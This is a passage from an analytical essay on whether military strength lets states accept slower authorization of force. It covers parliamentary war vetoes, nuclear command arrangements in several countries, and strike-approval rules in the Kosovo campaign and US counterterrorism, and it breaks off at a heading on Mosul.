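Each yearly regression had only 27 to 42 countries, and Peters and Wagner cite advice to use at least 60 to 100. They argue that a small sample is more likely to hide a real effect than to invent one. That is a fair defense of the direction of the result, but small samples also tend to make this kind of regression exaggerate the size of an effect. The standard error for the 1999 spending ratio implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.8, so higher spending could make a veto anywhere from slightly to far less likely. The ratio also fell from 0.64 in 2003 to 0.27 in 2004, although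 by their coding only Hungary and Cyprus changed their rules that year.

The results are weaker without the controls. The gap in average spending was significant at the 10 percent level in 7 of 16 years, and the gap in dispute scores in 6 of 13. Israel and the United States, neither of which has a veto, raise the averages of the no-veto group. Without Israel, the 1999 spending gap narrows to 1.6 percent for countries with a veto against 2.4 percent for those without, but the gap becomes significant in 10 of the 16 years because the remaining countries differ less from one another. Without the United States, the dispute gap is significant in only 5 of 13 years.

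The 16 years are not separate tests either. In 37 of the 49 countries the level of parliamentary control never changed, so each year mostly repeats the one before. Leaving out Israel, average military spending in countries without a veto fell from 3.0 percent of GDP in 1989 to 1.9 percent in 2004, about the level of the veto countries in 1989. If falling threat produced vetoes within a few years, vetoes should have spread, but four countries abolished theirs and only Cyprus introduced one.

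Causation could also run the other way. Peters and Wagner reject this for spending, because every parliament in the data controls the budget whether or not it has a veto. But a public that distrusts its army might want both a small budget and a veto, regardless of foreign threats. Reverse causation is a more obvious problem for the dispute score, because a parliament that can refuse missions may keep its country out of disputes. *Balancing Domestic Oversight with Collective Responsibility* (Morgan 2021), a literature review, reports that countries with strong parliamentary war powers participated significantly less in the 2003 Iraq war, but that a broader study of five missions found only modest evidence of such an effect.

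British tradition predicted the absence of a veto about as well as threat did. Under Britain's royal prerogative, the executive decides whether to use force, and many former colonies inherited the idea. In 1999, Commonwealth members made up 43 percent of the countries without a veto and 7 percent of those with one. Trinidad and Tobago had no veto, even though it had the smallest military budget in the data and a dispute score of zero for years. Head reports in *Australian War Powers Proposals Raise Constitutional, Legal and Political Concerns* that, after a review in 2023, Australia's government welcomed a parliamentary committee's view that decisions about armed conflict are fundamentally a prerogative of the executive.

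### Does losing a war produce a veto?

Peters and Wagner's 2010 working paper found that past military failure had no significant effect in any year it reported, but the 2013 journal version, *Executive Privilege or Parliamentary Proviso?*, lists severe past failure as a third explanation, next to threat and constitutional tradition. Both versions cover the same number of democracies.

The working paper's measure of failure helps explain how the answer could change. It took a country's battle deaths in interstate wars since 1939 relative to population, multiplied them by 100 if the country lost and by another 100 if it started the war, and divided by the years since. Germany scored above 7,000 in every year. No other country scored above 200, not even Japan, which also started and lost a war. Japan's score is probably low because the underlying data name only Germany as the initiator of the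 Second World War. A regression can't learn much from a variable on which one country is so far from all the rest, and the treatment of two or three countries could decide the result.

The individual cases are more persuasive than either regression. Wagner (2017), in *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions*, traces the German rule to the Second World War and notes that Japan is similarly constrained. Spain gave its parliament a veto in 2005, after the failure of the Iraq war. In these countries, the veto came from distrust over how governments had used their armies. Safety may have made the veto easier to accept, but it doesn't seem to have been the reason for it.

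### Threat and weakness are different things

Neither of the two measures compares a state with its opponents, so the study can't show directly whether stronger states can more safely accept vetoes. The dispute score comes close to measuring strength. The United States had the highest scores, above 19.7 in every year and 27.8 in 2001, while the next highest, Greece, reached 12.2. No other state was as hard to attack, but the United States scored high because it got involved in so many other countries' conflicts, often on the president's authority alone. A weak state with hostile neighbors can get the same score as a superpower with bases on every continent.

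The country list is more useful here than the regressions. In 2004 thirteen of the democracies had a veto:

- Germany and Japan, the only large economies among them
- Austria, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Macedonia, Sweden and Switzerland
- Papua New Guinea and Uruguay

None of the five nuclear-armed democracies in the data (the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel) had a parliamentary veto over war. If strength made a veto safer to have, and democracies adopted vetoes when it was safe to do so, most of the five would have had one. Israel has no veto even though it can defeat any of its neighbors, while Finland had one throughout the period even though it could not have defeated Russia.

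Many of these vetoes carried little security risk because they didn't cover emergencies. Ireland's government can respond to an actual invasion without asking parliament, and Denmark's can respond to an armed attack on the country or its forces. In Austria, ministers can send troops at once if the matter is urgent, and a parliamentary committee then has two weeks to stop the mission. The vetoes therefore apply mostly to peacekeeping and other countries' wars, where a small state loses little by arriving late or not at all. Israel couldn't separate emergencies from missions abroad as easily, since much of what it regards as self-defense takes place in Lebanon, Syria or Gaza.

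The American troops on their soil also gave Germany and Japan more room to decide slowly about using force. A state that relies partly on a stronger ally for its defense can deliberate about its own forces while the ally carries some of the burden. American power may therefore have done more to make parliamentary vetoes possible in other countries than in the United States.

### Four states that dropped the veto around NATO accession

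Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia all had a parliamentary veto after communism, but between 2000 and 2003 each exempted most missions under NATO or similar international commitments. Nearly all their missions were of that kind, so Wagner and colleagues count the veto as gone. The Czechs and Hungarians had joined NATO in 1999, and the other two joined in 2004.

Requiring parliamentary approval caused practical problems in Bulgaria during NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, when the alliance asked to use Bulgarian airspace. An earlier Constitutional Court ruling would have required parliament to approve every entry by NATO aircraft. The court decided that one vote was enough, and in 2003 it ruled that missions under treaty obligations needed no vote. In Hungary, a deployment required a two-thirds majority in parliament. NATO's secretary-general, George Robertson, complained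 in 2003 that such rules kept the country out of NATO missions, and a law that took effect that December let the government join them without asking parliament. Other missions, such as ad hoc coalitions, still needed a two-thirds vote. The Czech parliament rejected a similar amendment in June 1999 but passed one the next year, which allows the government to send troops on most international missions for up to 60 days without a vote.

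These countries gave up their vetoes just as they came under the protection of the world's strongest alliance, when the lower threat should have made a veto less risky to keep. But delay now affected their allies too. NATO's council decides unanimously, and an operation it has agreed on still has to wait if a national parliament must then vote. Wagner and colleagues leave open whether NATO pushed for the changes or governments used accession as a chance to escape their parliaments. The Czech government's persistence after losing the first vote is consistent with either explanation. Denmark and Germany kept their vetoes, so membership itself didn't require the change.

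Morgan looked at all eight countries that had a veto before they joined NATO in its first two eastward expansions. He adds Romania to the countries that dropped it, for a total of five. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania kept theirs. Their capitals are 491 to 540 miles from Moscow, compared with 934 to 1,104 miles for the other five, and the Soviet Union had annexed all three. If threat made states give up vetoes, these three should have been the first to do so.

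Military size explains the pattern better. The five countries whose parliaments lost the veto spent much more on their militaries in dollars than the Baltic states did, and Morgan suggests that NATO pressed hardest where it expected the most help. A Lithuanian company that arrives a month late barely affects a NATO operation. But eight countries are far too few to settle the matter.

### How the Bundestag's veto works

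Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has used its veto more thoroughly than any other. Until the 1990s most German lawyers and politicians read the constitution as allowing the armed forces to fight only in defense of Germany and its NATO allies. After allies criticized Germany for sending no troops to the 1991 Gulf War, the government began sending small contingents abroad, such as medics to Cambodia. In July 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that missions beyond self-defense were lawful, but that the Bundestag had to approve them in advance, and called the armed forces a "parliamentary army." Legislators wrote the details into law ten years later.

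The law has few exceptions. Rescue operations, preparations, and humanitarian missions on which soldiers carry weapons only for self-defense don't need prior approval. Wagner also lists secret special forces operations and staff posts in permanent multinational headquarters outside combat zones. For minor missions, the government can use a faster procedure. It circulates its request, and the mission goes ahead unless a parliamentary party or 5 percent of members object within seven days. The government used this procedure four times in 2005 and 2006, and Wagner found no later case. The parties preferred a recorded vote of the whole chamber, even for five soldiers at a headquarters in Liberia.

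The Bundestag's approval of a deployment expires, usually after 12 to 14 months, and any major change of size or task needs a new vote. It voted 18 times on the NATO force in Afghanistan alone. The system still works this way. In the spring, the government asked to keep up to 50 soldiers in Bosnia (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Fortführung des Bosnien-Einsatzes der Bundeswehr*). The Bundestag also held a 30-minute debate on a final extension of Germany's part in the UN mission in Lebanon (Hausding, 2026, *Letztmalige Verlängerung des Bundeswehreinsatzes im Libanon*). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made Germany far less safe than it was in 1994, yet the rule survives, which again suggests that such rules depend less on current threat than on their legal roots.

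The Bundestag's veto over deployments does not slow decisions to fire. In October the German government asked to keep up to 350 soldiers in the EU mission that defends ships in the Red Sea against the Houthis (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Bundeswehreinsatz im Roten Meer*). The Bundestag sets the place, the purpose, the maximum number of troops and the end date, and leaves each engagement to the crew. In effect, it delegates the use of force in advance for a year, within those limits. This veto delays the start of a mission by perhaps a few weeks and adds almost no delay afterwards, which even a fairly weak military can tolerate as long as nobody is invading.

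By 2017 the Bundestag had voted on deployments more than 140 times and had never refused one, with about 13 percent of votes against on average. Over the same period the US Congress authorized force three times. One explanation is that a governing majority won't vote against its own government. In 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied a vote on deploying troops in the US-led war on terror to the survival of his government, so coalition members who opposed the mission risked bringing him down. Wagner suggests instead that governments request only what they expect parliament to approve, and accept limits on size or tasks in return for wider support.

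A perfect record of approval fits both explanations, so the evidence has to come from the missions themselves. Wagner reads Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald's study of the restrictions that countries put on their troops in Afghanistan as showing that countries with powerful parliaments imposed more of them. Morgan reads the same study as showing that coalition governments did. Germany has both, so its case can't show which reading is right. If Wagner is right, the veto's main military drawback is that troops arrive with more restrictions on what they may do.

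Parliaments elsewhere have refused outright. Britain's House of Commons voted down strikes on Syria in 2013, and Turkey's parliament refused in 2003 to let the United States invade Iraq from Turkish soil. Turkey's refusal deprived the Americans of a northern front, but they still took Baghdad in about three weeks.

### A thousand votes on military missions

*Introducing the parliamentary deployment votes database* (Ostermann and Wagner, 2024) covers 1,022 votes on military missions in 21 countries between 1990 and 2019. The number of votes grew during the 1990s and then stayed at about 40 to 50 a year, so parliaments took part more often even though Wagner and colleagues found no trend towards formal vetoes. Countries differ widely in how often they vote and how much their parties disagree.

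Support for missions rose over the three decades. A party's ideology and whether it was in government both affected how it voted. Radical-left parties supported missions least, green and social-democratic parties more, and liberal, conservative and Christian-democratic parties most, with the radical right in between. The same order appears in Western and Eastern Europe, East Asia and North America, although these regions differ greatly in how powerful and how threatened they are. How often a parliamentary veto stops a mission may therefore depend more on who won the last election than on how powerful the country is.

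## What does nuclear command show about strong and weak states?

A parliament can take weeks to vote on a peacekeeping mission, but a leader who hears that nuclear missiles are on the way has only minutes to respond. If greater power gives a state time for slower authorization, it should do so in nuclear command, because a rich state can build more missiles, hide them better and pay for communications that survive an attack. A weak state with a few missiles and a strong neighbor can afford less of this, so one would expect it to give officers in the field the means to launch, while the strong state keeps them with its top leaders.

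### The always/never dilemma

Every nuclear-armed government wants its weapons always to fire when it gives the order and never when it doesn't. Scholars call this the always/never dilemma, because most steps towards one goal work against the other. If a missile crew has a warhead in place and can launch alone, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the president, but the crew could launch by mistake or against orders. If civilians keep the warhead in a vault 50 miles from the missile, misuse is much harder, but an enemy can stop the warhead from reaching the missile by bombing the road. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones.

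In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992/93), the political scientist Peter Feaver set out a framework for how new nuclear states would choose between assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the means of launch to themselves, through codes or custody of the warheads. Under delegative control, officers in the field hold usable weapons. Feaver had little reliable data on new nuclear states, so he relied on reasoning to predict what would push them towards each system. He expected leaders to delegate more if they had stable relations with their military, and to keep tight control if they had reason to fear a coup. He also expected more delegation when leaders had a greater need to keep the arsenal ready for immediate use, which he called time-urgency. Time-urgency rises when war looks likely, when an enemy could destroy the weapons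 or cut off the people who command them, and when the state plans to use them early.

Relative power matters mainly through time-urgency, since a small arsenal next to a strong enemy is most at risk. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, tested both of Feaver's expectations, about time-urgency and about coups, against India and Pakistan, which became openly nuclear-armed in 1998. He measured power with an index of population, energy use, steel production, and military spending and manpower. Both countries had a stronger neighbor, China for India and India for Pakistan, yet India kept tight control of its weapons and Pakistan did not. Feaver's expectation about coups also failed. India had never had a coup but still kept its officers away from the weapons, while Pakistan had had several and its army controlled the weapons.

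This test of relative power is unfair because it uses total power, which is the wrong measure. India and China meet in high mountains that give an invading army few routes. Pakistan's main cities lie close to the Indian border, much of which is open ground. India can be weaker than China overall and still have enough of a local margin to rule out a quick defeat, but Pakistan has no such margin against India.

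### When leaders hand over control

Every state gives its military the ability to launch nuclear weapons at some point, because military personnel have to fire them. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (nuclear command, control and communications), argues that states differ in when they do this. Arceneaux (2019), in the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Rubicon*, classifies states by this timing. Both focus more on ability than on authority, because a crew may have everything it needs to launch and still lack permission.

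Arceneaux reserves the term delegative control for states whose officers hold usable weapons even in peacetime. Under assertive control, leaders don't hand over usable weapons until late in a crisis, after heavy fighting or even a nuclear attack. Conditional control falls between the two. Leaders keep the warheads apart from the missiles in peacetime, then assemble the weapons and give them to officers early in a crisis, about when armies begin to mobilize. This is safe in peacetime but dangerous in a crisis, because an enemy who sees warheads leaving storage may think an attack is coming and strike first, and because inexperienced officers receive the weapons when people are most frightened.

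Narang also describes states that would send a nuclear signal during a war, hoping to bring in a stronger ally. In the 1973 war Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, allegedly ordered an operational check of nuclear forces that he meant Washington to notice. South Africa, which built six bombs, planned to reveal or test one if it was losing a war. A stronger ally can thus give a weak state some of the decision time it lacks on its own.

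In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux explains the timing with three questions, which he applies to every nuclear state except the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

| Superior enemy nearby? | Threats to the regime at home? | Military autonomy | Expected control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not considered | Delegative | Cold War France |
| Yes | Yes | Not considered | Conditional | Pakistan |
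| No | Yes | Not considered | Assertive | None of his detailed cases |
| No | No | High | Delegative | Britain |
| No | No | Low | Assertive | India |

The enemy in the first column must be decisively superior in conventional forces, close by, and able to cross the terrain. A state facing such an enemy can't count on its army to stop an invasion, so it threatens to use nuclear weapons against the invaders. That threat is hard to believe if the weapons are stored in pieces in a vault. Threats at home, such as coups or rebellions, make leaders less willing to keep weapons ready, because a rival could seize them. If a state has neither problem, Arceneaux expects the outcome to depend on how much autonomy the military has, since officers generally prefer to have their weapons ready and in their own hands.

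By his count, the framework fits nine of ten cases. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the framework has five possible paths and he already knew a good deal about the cases when he designed it. The framework also leaves room for judgment, as when the Soviet army counts as a nearby enemy for France but not for Britain because of the English Channel.

If he is right, a nearby superior enemy rules out assertive control, so weakness takes away the option of waiting. A state without such an enemy can keep control at the top, but it can end up at either extreme, depending on its domestic politics.

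### Pakistan, India and Britain

Pakistan is the clearest example of a state for which waiting is too dangerous. Since 1998 India has spent an average of $44.1 billion a year on its military, more than five times Pakistan's $7.9 billion. India's victory in their 1971 war turned the eastern half of Pakistan into Bangladesh. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who had worked on Pakistan's nuclear planning, told Arceneaux that in another war Indian forces would break through decisively within one to two weeks. Pakistan has therefore built a short-range missile, the Nasr, for use against an invading army. The threat works best if units near the front can fire after losing contact with headquarters.

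Pakistan has had four military takeovers and a long struggle with extremists. The army has dominated the nuclear program since General Zia ul-Haq's coup in 1977, and it doesn't want anyone else to get the weapons. In peacetime it keeps the warheads in pieces and away from the missiles, though analysts think the pieces are no more than ten kilometers apart. Arming a warhead takes a twelve-digit code, which technical teams at the bases can probably bypass. According to Arceneaux's *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023), the United States offered its own locks, but Pakistan refused them because it feared they would contain a way to disable its weapons.

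Pakistan's army would assemble the warheads early in a crisis and send some to the field. Narang warns that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a Nasr battery might have to judge alone whether the country was about to fall. Arceneaux classed Pakistan as delegative in his 2015 paper, but changed the label to conditional once he looked at peacetime and crisis separately. Outsiders know so little about these procedures that either label could be partly wrong.

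In India the prime minister alone can order a nuclear strike. The prime minister's office must separately authorize arming the weapons, dispersing them, fitting them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. At least until the mid-2000s, the atomic energy department held the nuclear cores, a defense research agency held the detonators, and the military had only the missiles and aircraft. Arceneaux attributes this to an old civilian distrust of officers. After independence India abolished the post of commander-in-chief. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, told Arceneaux that politicians feared nuclear weapons would give the military leverage over them.

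India is moving towards storing missiles in sealed canisters with the warheads already fitted, including on submarines. The Indian officials Arceneaux interviewed expected codes and procedures to keep control with the prime minister. Narang is less sure, and thinks India may hand over control earlier than it used to, particularly at sea.

Britain could delay a nuclear strike with far less risk than Pakistan, yet it gave its officers usable weapons from the start. In the 1950s and 1960s the Royal Air Force held all the parts of its bombs, which had no electronic locks, and its commanders could send up the bombers before ministers had made any decision. Britain has relied on missile submarines since 1969. Each prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" for every submarine, with instructions for the captain if an attack destroys the government. A crew has everything it needs to launch,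 and the Defence Ministry argues that coded locks are unnecessary because so many people have to act together.

Arceneaux attributes this to the autonomy of Britain's military, whose senior officers designed the early arrangements. He argues that fear of a surprise attack can't be the reason, because the delegation began before Britain thought its bombers vulnerable and outlasted the Soviet Union. His argument is stronger for the bombers than for the submarines. The letters matter only if the government in London has been destroyed, which a handful of warheads could do in a small, densely populated country however well its submarines hid. The government's vulnerability may explain the submarine arrangements just as well as the navy's autonomy does.

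### American generals with permission to launch

The United States is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that strong states keep tight control over force. In 1957 it had the world's largest economy and several thousand nuclear warheads, compared with the Soviet Union's several hundred. Yet in May of that year President Dwight Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons when there was no time for him or a successor to decide, an arrangement known as pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford presidencies.

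Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and insisted that the commanders use the utmost discretion, but not all of them seemed inclined to. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. A decade later the plans still gave commanders enormous latitude. If the president was dead or missing, they provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, so China could presumably have been destroyed for something the Soviet Union did. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders strike only one of the two, and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

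The reasons for pre-delegation had little to do with overall power. A surprise attack on Washington could have killed the president and everyone in line to succeed him. Communications that could survive every kind of attack were too expensive even for the United States, while pre-delegation cost almost nothing. The Americans were also weak where they expected to fight, since many analysts in the 1950s thought the Soviet Union had at least a ten-to-one lead over NATO in conventional forces. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, NATO's commander in Europe had advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets attacked Western Europe. Like Pakistan, NATO planned to make up for local weakness with weapons that its officers could use quickly.

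Narang points out that states may delegate control of nuclear weapons in peacetime for opposite reasons. A state may trust its personnel and safeguards so much that it sees little danger in delegating, as he thinks the United States did. Or it may accept the danger because it fears losing contact with its forces, as he suspects Pakistan briefly did after its 1998 tests. An observer can therefore infer little about a country's strength from the fact that its officers hold usable weapons.

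The United States later tightened control of its nuclear weapons. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code, and they allow only a few tries. A commander with advance permission to use a locked weapon can't do so without the code, but a commander who has the code can make an unauthorized launch look authorized to subordinates. In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the advance permissions. Whether any remain is secret.

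The American nuclear lead shrank throughout this period, and by 1976 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. If strength had allowed tighter control, the locks should have come in the 1950s and the advance permissions in the 1970s.

### Did strength or survivability buy the delay?

Between 1957 and 1976, the United States also gained weapons that an enemy could not find. The first American submarine with nuclear missiles went on patrol in 1960. A president with submarines at sea can wait to learn whether a warning is real, because the submarines can still retaliate the next day.

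Suppose a state has 40 missiles in silos and an enemy's first strike would destroy 90 percent of them. A leader who waits would have four left, which is a strong reason to launch before the attack lands. If the state moves 20 of the missiles to submarines that the enemy can't find, waiting leaves 22. A state with 400 missiles in silos would have 40 left after losing the same share, so a larger arsenal also makes it easier to wait. This ability to wait is military slack in the strict sense, and hiding missiles creates it more cheaply than building more.

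China shows that a state may need little strength to accept slow authorization of its nuclear weapons. For most of its nuclear history it was much weaker than the United States and had a small force of land-based missiles, yet it stored the warheads separately. It has practiced fitting them under the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack. Narang considers it perhaps the only state that plans to absorb a nuclear strike before giving its forces the ability to launch. China could accept this delay because it wanted its weapons only to deter nuclear attack, and late retaliation can do that if the enemy is fairly sure it will come. It also faced no army likely to overrun it. As it has grown richer, it may have become less willing to wait. Since 2020, the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have described a move towards launching on warning, before enemy missiles arrive.

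Arceneaux finds that an arsenal's vulnerability does little to explain who controls it. India relied mainly on aircraft for years, with two nuclear-armed neighbors a short flight away, but still kept its weapons disassembled and accepted a higher risk that it wouldn't be able to retaliate. Survivable weapons make waiting less risky, but a government can also choose to wait without them and accept the full risk.

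Money helps most with communications. A leader who plans to keep control of nuclear weapons until after a nuclear strike needs the links to missile units to keep working afterwards, and Narang judges that this takes as much investment as the American system. North Korea reportedly once relied for nuclear command on its cell phone network, which an enemy could jam at the start of a war. Narang and Arceneaux both expect Kim Jong Un, who controls the weapons personally in peacetime, to hand them over early in a crisis.

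Submarines give leaders the most time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have often had the fewest locks against unauthorized launch. A submarine can lose contact with its government for ordinary reasons, so American crews in the Cold War could physically launch without a message from outside, and British crews still can.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union found a different way to let its leaders wait, a system called Perimeter that entered service in 1985 and is better known in the West as the Dead Hand. Feaver and Geers mention it as an example of nearly automatic retaliation, but Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, described two steps that people controlled. The leadership had to switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the General Staff went dead, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets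 that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew across the country.

A Soviet leader with an ambiguous warning could turn Perimeter on and wait, instead of firing at once for fear of being dead in ten minutes. Like Eisenhower's instructions, Perimeter gave permission in advance, but only to a few officers, and only after the leadership had activated the system and its sensors had registered an attack. If faulty sensors had reported an attack while the communications link was broken, the decision could have fallen to a crew that knew almost nothing. Moscow also kept the system secret, so it could not deter an enemy from attacking the leadership.

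Perimeter fits the strength hypothesis poorly. The Soviet Union built it at a time of nuclear parity, when its opponent's missiles in Europe could arrive within minutes. This short warning time gave it a strong incentive to find a way to wait before launching, and the solution was technical and fairly cheap.

### The leader's monopoly

Locks, codes and split custody stop officers from launching without the leader, but they don't require the leader to get anyone else's agreement. Assertive control often protects one person's monopoly on the launch decision. In India, for example, three separate organizations held the parts of a weapon, but all answered to the same government. An Indian defense scientist or a Pakistani technician can obstruct a launch, but neither has a recognized right to refuse a properly authorized one.

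In the United States, the president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch and can consult advisers but needs nobody's consent. The officers who pass on the order check that it is genuine, and it takes two people to carry it out in a missile silo, but if a crew refuses, other crews can launch in its place. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* describes presidential authority as the nuclear field's solution to the problem of civilian control, but calls the result precarious because presidents may defer to military expertise. The proposed US ban on letting AI make launch decisions would not change the president's sole authority.

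On paper, Russia comes closer to a distributed veto than the United States does. According to Arceneaux, its procedures require the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together. But the president appoints the other two and can dismiss them, so it is doubtful that either could refuse for long. Russia is also weaker than NATO in conventional forces and, by Arceneaux's classification, hands weapons to its officers early in a crisis. Relative power alone does not determine how many officials must approve nuclear use or when officers receive the weapons.

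The United States could accept the delay of giving people other than the president a real veto, at least over nuclear first strikes. A president considering a first strike usually has hours or days to decide, and submarines protect the ability to retaliate in the meantime. Since 2016, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring a declaration of war from Congress before a first strike, but Congress has not passed their bill.

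The United States has long threatened to use nuclear weapons first if an enemy overruns its allies. The best objection to requiring Congress's approval is that an enemy might doubt this threat if several hundred legislators had to vote on it. A public debate would also warn an enemy whose missiles the president hoped to destroy before launch. These are serious objections to a vote of the whole Congress, but weaker ones to requiring the consent of two or three congressional leaders, who could meet in secret within the hour. Their veto would still weaken the threat somewhat, because any of them might say no. The United States has time to seek consent before using nuclear weapons first, so the dispute is about whether a president should have to risk being refused.

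Retaliation after the destruction of a government leaves no time for consultation, but the instructions for it can be written years ahead. A British prime minister could agree on the letter of last resort with the leader of the opposition and a senior judge without delaying the submarine's response. In practice the prime minister decides alone, and officials destroy the letters unopened when a new prime minister takes office.

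## Do dominant militaries keep their approval rules in war?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nuclear procedures show only what states plan to do. Conventional wars between unequal opponents are a better test of how governments behave in war. In each of the wars below, the stronger side could have taken longer to approve most of its strikes with little risk of defeat. Some governments did take longer, while others shortened their approval chains, in one case within hours.

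### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, whose forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of the Serbian province of Kosovo. According to NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)*, the war lasted 78 days and ended when Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw. The alliance flew about 38,000 sorties, lost two aircraft to enemy fire and had no combat deaths.

Few approval chains have included as many people outside the military as NATO's did during its 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. Staff officers proposed targets and estimated how many civilians each strike might kill. Commanders could approve most targets themselves, but targets in central Belgrade or with high casualty estimates usually went to political leaders, chiefly in Washington, London and Paris. President Bill Clinton reviewed some personally. This came close to a distributed veto, because the United States could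 not remove a French president who refused a target.

President Jacques Chirac objected to bombing the bridges in Belgrade, which were still standing when the war ended. He also resisted strikes in Montenegro, the smaller Yugoslav republic, whose government was at odds with Belgrade. The Dutch reportedly objected to a strike on a residence of Yugoslav President Slobodan Milosevic because a Rembrandt hung there.

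Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign, hated the arrangement. *Allied unity* recounts how he publicly criticized France that October for vetoing attacks. In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Short complains that people other than professional soldiers, sailors and airmen picked the targets, and calls the result "victory by happenstance more than victory by design." He wanted to target Milosevic and the ruling elite around him rather than the army in Kosovo.

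Short may be right that heavier attacks on Belgrade in the first week would have ended the war sooner, but nobody can check, and the vetoes were not the only limit on the bombing. Clouds hid targets on most days. NATO's leaders had publicly ruled out a ground invasion, so the Yugoslav army could disperse and hide instead of massing to defend the border. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study, describes the campaign as "a battle of constraints", and the Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo* includes the wish to avoid NATO losses and civilian deaths among the constraints. The alliance's leaders also expected Milosevic to give in within days, so they started with only 169 targets on their list, which grew to 976 by June.

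The delay cost NATO money and strained its unity. It may have harmed the Albanians in Kosovo far more, since Yugoslav forces expelled over 800,000 of them during the war. Faster approval might not have prevented this, because aircraft at 15,000 feet are bad at stopping riflemen who go from house to house. Still, NATO could accept a 78-day war partly because other people suffered most from it.

The veto also weakened as the war went on. *Allied unity* argues that NATO effectively bypassed its reluctant members when it extended the air strikes in order to win. By the sixtieth day, a government that refused a target risked being blamed for a NATO defeat, rather than just causing an argument as it would have on the fifth.

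Having many reviewers did not stop an American bomber from hitting the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake on May 7, killing three people. The CIA had proposed the building as a target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and American databases still listed the embassy at its old address across the city. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that summer that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and told colleagues, but that his doubts never reached anyone who could have stopped the strike. Everyone above him was checking the target against the same wrong information. NATO then stopped bombing central Belgrade for about two weeks.

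### Four sets of American rules for the same enemies

The United States developed a different kind of slow approval for strikes on suspected terrorists in places such as Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan. These enemies could not defeat the United States, and a week's delay rarely put American troops at risk. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set standards for such strikes well beyond the law of war. Utah Public Radio (2016) lists the main conditions, including "near certainty" that the target was present, "near certainty" that the strike would not kill or injure any non-combatants, and an assessment that capture wasn't feasible.

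The department that wanted the strike first judged whether the target was lawful. Other agencies then reviewed the proposal, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Policy for Deadly RPA Strikes Released*, the president made the final decision. The Intercept (2016) notes that the process centered on the National Security Council, the president's own staff. Everyone involved worked for the president, so their reviews served as advice on a decision he alone controlled.

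The near-certainty standard still allowed deadly mistakes. In January 2015, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, a US drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Nobody in the approval chain knew the hostages were there, and additional approvers would have been looking at the same video.

Later presidents rewrote the rules three times.

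| Rules | Who approved a strike | Certainty that the target was present | Certainty that no civilians would be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Obama | Several agencies, then the president | Near | Near |
| 2017, Trump | Commanders, under a plan for each country | Reasonable | Near, with exceptions |
| 2022, Biden | The president, for most new targets | Near | Near |
| 2025, Trump | Commanders | Not published | Not published |

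The White House (2017) replaced the 2013 guidance. It acknowledged that the United States often holds itself to higher standards than the law requires. Its rules didn't apply to strikes in self-defense by American units or in defense of foreign partner forces, which is a broad exemption when American advisers accompany Somali troops on raids. President Biden suspended the 2017 rules when he took office and issued his own in October 2022. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had again eased the limits on what commanders could approve.

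American superiority over these groups hardly changed in those twelve years, so it can't explain why the rules swung back and forth. Changes of president explain the timing much better. The effect was large. US strikes in Yemen roughly tripled between 2016 and 2017, and strikes in Somalia rose from about ten in 2024 to more than a hundred in 2025.

The rise in Yemen began before the 2017 rules existed. The Obama guidance applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", and in March 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Yemen and Somalia to be such areas. The old approval process no longer applied there, although its text had not changed. Leaders can easily keep a rule like this on the books because they can avoid it by reclassifying a place as an area of active hostilities.

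Despite its enormous worldwide military lead, the United States sometimes had almost no local margin of safety. On August 29, 2021, its last troops in Afghanistan were crowded into Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members three days earlier. A drone crew followed a white car for about eight hours. Commanders mistook it for a second bomb and, believing they had only minutes to act, destroyed it under the looser standard of reasonable certainty. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

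### Lower-ranking officers and the battle for Mosul

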